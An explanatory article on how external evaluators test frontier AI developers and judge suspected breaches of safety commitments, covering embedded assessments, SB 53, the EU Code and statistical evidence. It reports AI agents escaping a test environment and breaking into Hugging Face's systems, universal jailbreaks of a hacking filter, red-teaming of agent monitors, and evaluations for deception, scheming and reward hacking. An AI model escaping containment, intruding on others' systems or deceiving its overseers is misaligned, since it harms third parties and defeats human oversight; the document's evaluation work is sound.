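# How External AI Evaluators Should Report Suspected Safety Violations

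## Who external evaluators are and how they work with developers

An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. The most relevant companies here are those developing the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a few competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI. Developers do much of their safety testing themselves, but they have a financial interest in the result. An outside team has less at stake and may check for problems the staff did not consider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason for using outsiders. A developer cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions.

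Much of what evaluators check comes from a developer's safety framework, the document that states which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches "High" when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" when it could open new ones. OpenAI promised not to deploy a High model without safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. An evaluator who measures a capability may therefore find that one of the developer's commitments now applies, even if nobody asked them to check. The frameworks contain weaker commitments on external testing itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment to external evaluation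 "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

An evaluator tests a checkpoint, one saved version of a model. Training may continue after the test, so the public version can behave differently. Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort used to bring out what a model can do, so a low score may come from an incapable model or a half-hearted test. Both problems arose with GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became the Berkeley nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), tested early versions of that model for OpenAI. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the testers said that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version and further training of the model by the testers themselves. In red-teaming, the evaluator plays the adversary and tries to make a model or a safeguard fail.

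### Five kinds of evaluator

Evaluators differ in what they can access, who pays them and what agreements they have signed. These differences largely determine what they can learn about a developer and whom they are free to tell.

| Kind of evaluator | Access | Who pays | Basis of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | The released product, through a public account | The researcher, a grant or a bug bounty | Terms of service |
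| Contracted pre-release tester | Checkpoints, usually through a remote interface | The developer or outside funders; some developers supply computing credits | Testing contract |
| Embedded assessor | Internal systems, staff and documents | Varies; some assessors refuse the developer's money | Negotiated access agreement |
| Statutory auditor | What the audit requires | The developer | A statute, and a contract under it |
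| Government institute | Models and safeguards that the developer shares | Taxpayers | Partnership with the developer |

An independent researcher has the same access as any customer. The closest thing they have to a contract with the developer is often a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company rewards people who report flaws to it. In its answers in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it permits and encourages "responsible red teaming" by good-faith researchers through its own bug bounty.

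Contracted testers get access to models earlier. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged a broad set of evaluations on subjects that included long-running autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking. Embedded assessors work inside the company, usually on its premises, with nearly the same access as an employee.

Only statutory auditors have a role that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance each year, though the developers hire the auditor themselves. Even government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have worked with developers by agreement. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes "testing partnerships" with both.

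These labels describe individual engagements better than they describe organisations. METR, for example, has been a contracted tester and an embedded assessor, and has also reviewed developers' documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, says that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. An outside body that works closely with a developer can therefore disagree with it in public, at least where the contract allows it.

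### An ordinary engagement, from contract to report

The most familiar form of external evaluation is the contracted pre-release test. The developer and tester first agree on scope and confidentiality. OpenAI describes its scoping as open-ended, with the outside team using its own methods to reach a claim about one capability or risk. The developer then gives the tester access to a checkpoint, typically through an API, which lets the tester's software send prompts to the model while it stays on the developer's servers. Some testers also get a version with refusals removed, so they can measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. The tester runs its tasks and keeps the transcripts and scores. It doesn't need to meet the people who decide whether to release the model at any point in this process.

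The developer usually sees the findings first. METR followed this order in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve which of its non-public evidence went into the public report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix findings before publication, as one of the seven principles for assessors it issued in September 2026.

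The public learns the results from a summary in the developer's system card (the document that accompanies a model's release), a report by the tester, or both. Some testers cannot publish on their own authority. For example, the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio conducts narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's permission to release the results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

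The developer runs the servers, so it can cut off the tester's access whatever remedy the contract may give the tester. It can also choose not to invite the tester back for the next model, which it can do without breaching the contract. This probably matters more to an organisation whose work depends on early access. The tester can withdraw and, if the confidentiality terms allow, say why.

### The embedded arrangements of 2026

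Testing through an API reveals little about how a company supervises the models it uses internally, and in 2026 METR began to test from inside companies. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation included six days on site at OpenAI. The two nonprofits also reviewed OpenAI's agent monitoring between 21 July and 11 August.

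For the monitoring review, each nonprofit sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers could not tell whether the summary had been redacted.

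On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators because he considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

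Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. Anthropic has committed to METR publishing the results of its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR needs no prior approval to publish, and its remit covers incidents and safety practices as well as models.

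Anthropic may request redactions only in limited categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. The exclusion of privileged material deserves more attention than it has had. Customer data will seldom show whether a developer kept a promise, but a company lawyer's advice on whether a planned release would breach the safety framework could be the best evidence, and it would ordinarily be privileged. Publication is also better suited to finished findings than to suspicions, which an evaluator might prefer to raise with an authority in confidence.

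These terms do not cover everything METR does at Anthropic. In November, under an arrangement that began earlier, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the redacted evidence would have given competitors a roadmap for going faster.

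OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Their terms vary a good deal.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of how an evaluator works with a developer in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the measure its developer uses to train or score it). OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text before release and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The public report excludes results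 about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that the assessors may publish what they learn in these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the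 refusal.

The other two arrangements are looser. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR. The first covers misaligned behaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is hard to see it as scrutiny in the sense Amodei described.

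Critics quickly compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that no standards for embedded evaluation yet exist. The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce's own announcement says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI suggests, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens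 AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the pilots still satisfy the looser wording of the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

OpenAI's point about standards is only partly fair. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluation, covers minimum operating conditions in a document called AEF-1, and Transluce will use that document to record the conditions of its pilot. Charnock and colleagues note that the Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined some minimum conditions for their credibility. Developers don't have to meet any of these conditions. For now, the pratical use of the standards is in disclosure, because readers who know the conditions of an assessment can judge how much to trust its conclusions.

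### When the developer is the suspect

Most of these arrangements are meant to help the developer find weaknesses it wants to know about, such as gaps in its monitoring or tests that miss deceptive behaviour. It therefore makes sense for the developer to read the findings first and have time to fix the problems. This order works badly if the finding is that the developer broke a commitment.

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells an Apollo assessor that a team skipped a test that the safety framework requires. Apollo cannot publish the remark unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo finds independent proof, which may be in documents that OpenAI is entitled to withhold or redact. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, but readers would not know what. If Transluce had found the skipped test and it concerned an internal-only model, Transluce could not publish the result.

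Escalation means taking a concern to a higher or outside body when the first recipient does not resolve it. Charnock and colleagues describe four possible designs: no formal procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government body. They recommend using the senior employee and the board now. As the practice matures, they recommend adding a government body for serious or unresolved concerns where the other mechanisms have failed. They also say developers are likely to worry that embedded assessment will uncover improprieties and create legal risk.

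Disagreements between Transluce and OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also raise concerns with the Committee directly. The announcement describes no step beyond the board, such as going to a regulator, and does not state whether Transluce's staff could report a suspected violation to a public authority without breaching their agreement.

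## What counts as a suspected safety violation

A suspected violation is a reasonable but unproven belief that a developer has broken a safety law or a safety commitment, which is a specific promise about safety made in, for example, its framework, a contract, a public pledge or a legal filing. The engineer in the Apollo example described a team that skipped a test the framework requires. An evaluator should be able to quote the promise or law and say which facts would break it. An evaluator who can't yet identify a promise or law may have found something serious, but it doesn't yet count as a suspected violation.

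### Findings that resemble violations

Evaluators mostly find flaws in models. While OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking a filter meant to block dangerous hacking requests. They found six universal jailbreaks, techniques that beat the filter on every sample request. AISI developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI disclosed all this in the model's system card and said it would fix the gaps. It had never promised an unbeatable filter, so the jailbreaks did not mean it had broken a commitment. The red-teamers would have had good reason to suspect a violation if OpenAI had written that they found nothing.

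A safety incident is an event, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, and it can happen even to a developer that has kept all its promises. A developer can also ignore a promise for months without an incident. But a developer breaks the law if it misses a legal deadline for reporting an incident, whatever caused the incident. SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, gives developers 15 days to report certain incidents to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. If a model deceives testers in an evaluation designed to bring out deception, the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident.

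Developers also disclose dangerous capabilities, as their frameworks require. OpenAI said, for example, that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. An evaluator who confirms that rating shows only that OpenAI told the truth. But the rating triggers further duties, which OpenAI could violate.

Finally, an evaluator may think a framework is too weak. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains detailed voluntary commitments, and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the second document much thinner and objects that it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels, but she expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with it. Her complaint is about policy, and reporting it as a violation would only confuse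 the recipient. The exception is a framework that falls below a legal minimum. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, so leaving one out is a violation, though covering it unconvincingly may not be.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks and follow them, but nobody could fine them for breaking that promise. SB 53 changed this in January 2026 for large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

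Lawmakers originally set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill's amendments. Gallagher doubts that the lower figure will deter a company worth hundreds of billions. The penalty clause does not define a single violation, so a court could count a safeguard that was missing for ninety days as one violation or ninety.

The state enforces the commitments a developer chose to write, so an evaluator first has to establish which document is enforceable under SB 53. A breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may carry no penalty under the law if the company's Frontier Compliance Framework doesn't contain the same promise. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. According to the Assembly's analysis, statements are exempt if the developer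 made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances.

The EU AI Act also imposes safety duties on providers of the most capable models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, while Meta declined and must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories promise, for example, that they "will implement appropriate security mitigations" to meet a security goal they set themselves, which must at least cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Departing from the Code does not automatically breach the Act, so the evaluator must also argue that the departure breached the Act itself, a step that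 isn't needed in California.

Consumer-protection law covers promises that appear in neither kind of document. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has used this power since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even where no law required them to publish one. The FTC could treat a safety promise on a company's website similarly, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

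California is now testing its Unfair Competition Law in this way. On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI under that law and the law of public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during experimental testing while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, among other remedies, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

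Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sought an injunction against five developers under the same law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If these cases succeed, evaluators will need to compare a developer's conduct with its blog posts and public assurances as well as its framework.

### How strong the suspicion must be

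Laws differ on how sure a person must be before reporting. SB 53 protects certain employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information discloses a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. California courts read similar wording in the state's general whistleblower law to require that the employee actually held the belief and that a reasonable person with the same information could have held it, even if it turns out to be wrong. The EU Code uses a similar standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", while SB 53 requires only good faith when staff use a large developer's anonymous internal channel. These provisions were written for employees, but their wording could work equally well for evaluators.

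The terms "aware" and "likely" come from US securities law. An auditor who becomes "aware of information indicating" that a listed company has or may have acted illegally must determine whether it is "likely" that the illegal act occurred. That determination affects what the auditor must do next.

In the skipped-test example, the Apollo assessor becomes aware of a possible violation as soon as the engineer mentions it, even if the assessor doubts the story. To have reasonable cause, the assessor would want to confirm that the engineer was in a position to know and that the framework required this test for this model. It would also help if the system card reported no result for the test. To call the violation likely, the assessor would also have to weigh innocent explanations, such as that another team ran the test or that an authorised person granted an exception. This would usually require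 logs or approvals that only OpenAI holds. Where the evidence is a test score, its statistical uncertainty matters too.

The best threshold for a suspected violation is "reasonable cause to believe". If awareness were enough, evaluators would have to report every rumour. If they had to show that a violation was likely, a developer could prevent a report by withholding documents, and the evaluators with the least access would rarely meet the threshold. A higher threshold would reduce mistaken accusations, which can damage a company and make others less willing to admit evaluators. That risk is a strong reason not to accuse a developer publicly on mere suspicion, but a weaker reason not to question the developer privately or make a confidential report, since the recipient can still check the facts.

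English courts have applied an even lower standard in money-laundering cases, where they have described suspicion as a possibility that is "more than fanciful". Banks can work with this standard because they send many brief reports about customers to an agency that sorts through them. An AI evaluator works with only a few developers and would probably soon lose their cooperation if it reported every possibility that met this standard.

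### Whether the breach matters

Financial auditors call an error material if it could reasonably be expected to influence people who rely on the accounts. They often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit. US regulators warn them against relying on the percentage alone, because a small error can be material if it hides an illegal act or makes a loss look like a profit.

An AI evaluator has no profit figure to start from, but can still ask whether the breach would have changed a decision by someone relying on the promise, who might be a board member approving a release, a regulator or a hospital choosing a model. The answer depends on the harm the promise was supposed to prevent and on whether another safeguard covered the gap. Publishing complete test results two days late would seldom change anyone's decision. Releasing a model without a required biological-weapons test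 would matter even if a later test found the model harmless, because the people who approved the release did not know the risk they were taking. Evaluators should therefore judge a breach by what the developer knew at the time rather than by how the release turned out.

Concealment can make a minor breach material. If an employee forgets to log one approval, the evaluator can ask for a correction. But if the employee invents the approval afterwards, the evaluator has reason to doubt the other entries in the log.

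Materiality should affect how urgently an evaluator acts and how far they escalate, but not whether a breach counts as a violation. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only material ones, but its penalty for failing to follow a framework has no such limit and varies with severity. An evaluator who ignores small breaches may also miss a pattern, so it makes sense to record them all.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

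Within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, the Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's framework requires models with High cybersecurity capability to have safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" of its compliance. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

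The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High model used internally needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, running too late to stop harm, and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the safeguards than about whether the framework required them.

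OpenAI and The Midas Project disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project said this evidence could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The system card also mentions that CAISI saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This observation does not measure long-range autonomy, but an evaluator would want to know why OpenAI gave it so little weight.

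The allegation meets the definition of a suspected violation because it identifies a particular commitment, and OpenAI acknowledged that readers could understand the commitment as the Midas Project did. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. It is harder to say whether a violation was likely. Early drafts of the framework could show what OpenAI originally meant, and internal messages could show whether staff noticed the ambiguity before or after they rated the model High. If they noticed it only afterwards, OpenAI's explanation becomes less convincing. One could also reasonably argue that private intentions should matter little, because the public and the state could rely only on the published text.

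California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) notes that the models had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer cite its models' lack of autonomy.

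Experts also told Nolan that the models might have reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported them, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face fit the definition, which refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review. Nolan's description of the framework as voluntary is true of its origin but omits the penalty that SB 53 now imposes on developers for breaking a framework they have published under that law.

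### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one, which it calls a model card, about three weeks later and a fuller version at the end of April. It explained the delay by describing the March version as experimental. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google said that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

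Here the dates were public and undisputed. The accusation was weaker on what Google had promised, because neither of its pledges set a deadline. In Seoul, Google had agreed to "provide public transparency" about how it carried out its commitments. Its 2023 pledge to the White House was more specific and called for reports on all new significant public releases, but didn't say when they were due. A report that arrives weeks after the public starts using a model is of limited use to anyone deciding whether to use it, so the critics had good grounds for saying that Google had neglected the purpose of its pledges, but weaker grounds for saying that it had broken their terms.

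The same conduct would be easier to judge today. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The law does not count access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model as deployment, so Google could still argue that an experimental release fell outside the rule, but that would be difficult for a model that ordinary users could choose in an app.

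Outsiders raised both disputes from public documents, without a contract, a checkpoint or a conversation with staff. The documents were enough to show a gap between what a company promised and how it released a model, but not what OpenAI's staff had understood their framework to mean or what safety information Google had when it released the model. Evaluators inside a company might be able to find out, if their agreements let them investigate and report what they find.

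### Vague and rewritten promises

Some promises are too vague for this kind of comparison. A developer that commits to external testing "as appropriate" can still decide for itself when testing is appropriate. OpenAI promised "more isolated" test environments after the Hugging Face incident, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but almost any improvement would satisfy that promise.

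An evaluator can still ask whether the developer made the decision it left to its own judgment. If staff considered an external test and gave a sensible reason for not commissioning one, the evaluator may disagree but has no violation to report. If nobody considered the question, or the stated reason was false, the suspicion is much stronger. In either case, the evaluator needs process evidence, which means records of what the developer's staff did.

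Breaches are easier to detect when a commitment sets a numerical threshold, but companies can still dispute them. Gallagher recounts that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of models that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. An evaluator could check whether the framework contained that exception at the time of release, which is a much narrower question than whether a safeguard was "appropriate".

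A developer can also change the promise before anyone tests it. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Such pressure is a reasonable ground for withdrawing a promise that a company is unlikely to keep, since leaving it in place may make testing worse. But Gallagher is also right to worry that a rule offers little protection if developers can always withdraw it when it becomes burdensome.

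SB 53 allows these changes, but a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a developer openly replaces a rule before the relevant conduct, evaluators can criticize the policy, but they don't have a suspected violation, however convenient the timing. They do have one if the conduct came first, or if the developer kept telling the public that the old rule applied. In its note on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced a narrower meaning without changing the framework's text, which falls somewhere between a revision and an interpretation. Evaluators should keep a dated copy of each framework from the start of an engagement and judge the developer's conduct by the version in force at the time.

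## How evidence from model behaviour differs from financial evidence

A dated copy of the framework establishes what a developer promised, but an evaluator also has to establish what the developer did. Most AI evaluators work with model-behaviour evidence, meaning the transcripts, scores and rates from tests on a model. Financial auditors work mainly with records of what people did, and they have detailed rules on which records are good enough. Those rules help show how much an unexpected test score can prove about the model's developer.

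### What a financial auditor collects

Suppose a company records a $200,000 sale on 30 December. To check it, an auditor traces the entry back to the contract, the shipping document and the customer's payment. The US rules for weighing such evidence are in *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. Evidence is also more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly. Auditors can question staff at any stage, but they can't conclude from the answers alone that one of the company's controls works.

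An auditor who traces recorded sales back to documents won't find a sale that the company left out. To find one, the auditor starts from the shipping documents and checks that each led to an entry, as PCAOB's *AS 2315* describes.

Under PCAOB's *AS 2310*, an auditor checking cash in a bank account should either write to the bank for confirmation or look directly at the bank's records. The auditor chooses the accounts, sends the requests and receives the replies, so the company has little opportunity to alter them. Some auditors leave the balance blank for the bank to fill in, because a bank may agree too readily to a figure it is given.

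Auditors seldom check every transaction. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds that the company overstated those 50 items by $3,000 in total. Multiplying by twenty gives a projected error of $60,000. The auditor compares this with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. If that were $50,000, the account would fail. A projection of $45,000 would still be worrying, because the sample could understate the true error. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires auditors, when they plan the work, to set a specific materiality amount for the financial statements as a whole and a lower amount for the tolerable misstatement.

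By the end of an audit, the auditor can say whether a past event happened, when, and for how much. Settled accounting rules then determine how the company should have recorded it. For example, if the rules count a sale from shipment and the goods left on 3 January, a company that recorded the sale in the previous year made an error, and a second auditor with the same documents would almost certainly agree. If the error conceals an illegal act, the auditor may also have a duty to report it.

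### Twelve successes in twenty runs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software normally chooses each word partly at random. A test of what a model can do therefore measures a success rate, and a short test gives only a rough estimate of that rate.

In a hypothetical case, a framework requires a safeguard on any model that succeeds in at least 50% of its attempts at a set of hacking tasks. The developer reports 35% and releases the model without the safeguard. An external evaluator then tests the model in 20 runs and sees 12 successes, or 60%.

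If every run has the same chance *p* of success and no run affects another, the chance of seeing at least 12 successes is $\sum_{k=12}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$. The result depends heavily on the model's true rate:

| True success rate | Chance of 12 or more successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| 35% | About 2% |
| 40% | About 6% |
| 45% | About 13% |
| 50% | About 25% |
| 60% | About 60% |

If the developer's 35% figure were right, a result like the evaluator's would occur about one time in fifty, which is a good reason to question the figure. But a model with a true rate of 45%, which would not need the safeguard, would produce such a result about one time in eight.

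The exact 95% confidence interval, from about 36% to 81%, comes from the same formula. Its lower limit is the rate at which 12 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer would. The developer's reported 35% falls just below the interval, which is evidence against that figure. The 50% threshold falls well inside it, so the evaluator has not shown that the model crossed the threshold.

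Taken alone, the evaluator's result arguably still makes 60% the best single estimate. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would now put the chance that the true rate exceeds 50% at about 80%. But the evaluator also has the developer's measurement, and its weight depends on the number of runs behind it. If the developer saw 7 successes in 20 runs, its interval is about 15% to 59%, so its test was also too small to rule out 50%. Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing two small samples, gives about a 20% chance of a gap this wide even if both teams measured the same rate. If the developer saw 70 successes in 200 runs, its interval is about 28% to 42%, and the gap between the two results is hard to explain by chance.

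The evaluator's procedure also needs checking. If the 20 runs were four tasks repeated five times each, a single easy task could account for five of the successes, and the real uncertainty would be greater than the interval shows. An evaluator who keeps testing until the score looks bad will get a bad score more often than the table indicates. Someone who checks fifty accurate figures this way should expect about one result this extreme by chance.

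More runs would help, if the evaluator is allowed to keep testing after a suspicion arises. With 120 successes in 200 independent runs, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. The evaluator could then say with some confidence that the model's success rate exceeds 50% under the test conditions.

Those conditions may differ from the developer's. Suppose the developer gave the model one attempt at each task, while the evaluator allowed two and counted a success if either worked. If each attempt had a 35% chance of success, the model would fail both about 42% of the time and succeed at least once about 58%. The second attempt would explain nearly the whole gap, and both teams would have measured correctly. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Better prompts, extra tools or a larger computing budget could also raise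 the score.

The wording of the framework determines which measurement counts. If the threshold applies to a single attempt, a score from two attempts doesn't show a breach. If the developer promised a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, a weak test may itself be a breach. Either side could therefore dispute a score of 50% reported without the testing conditions. An international network of government bodies that study how to measure advanced AI has agreed that evaluators should test either best-case performance or expected real-world use, depending on the purpose, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For a threshold meant to protect against determined attackers, best-case performance seems the better choice, since attackers can try again.

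Even a perfect test score is limited evidence. If a safeguard blocks all 300 dangerous requests in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* for which $(1-p)^{300}=0.05$, or about 1%. A safeguard with that failure rate would let through 10,000 of every million such requests. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor checking whether staff followed a control might accept a deviation rate of 5%, and finding no deviations in 59 randomly chosen items would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. A filter against requests for help with biological weapons would need a much lower failure rate. The 1% bound also applies only to requests similar to the 300 tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

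### One model, three estimates

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run without stopping.

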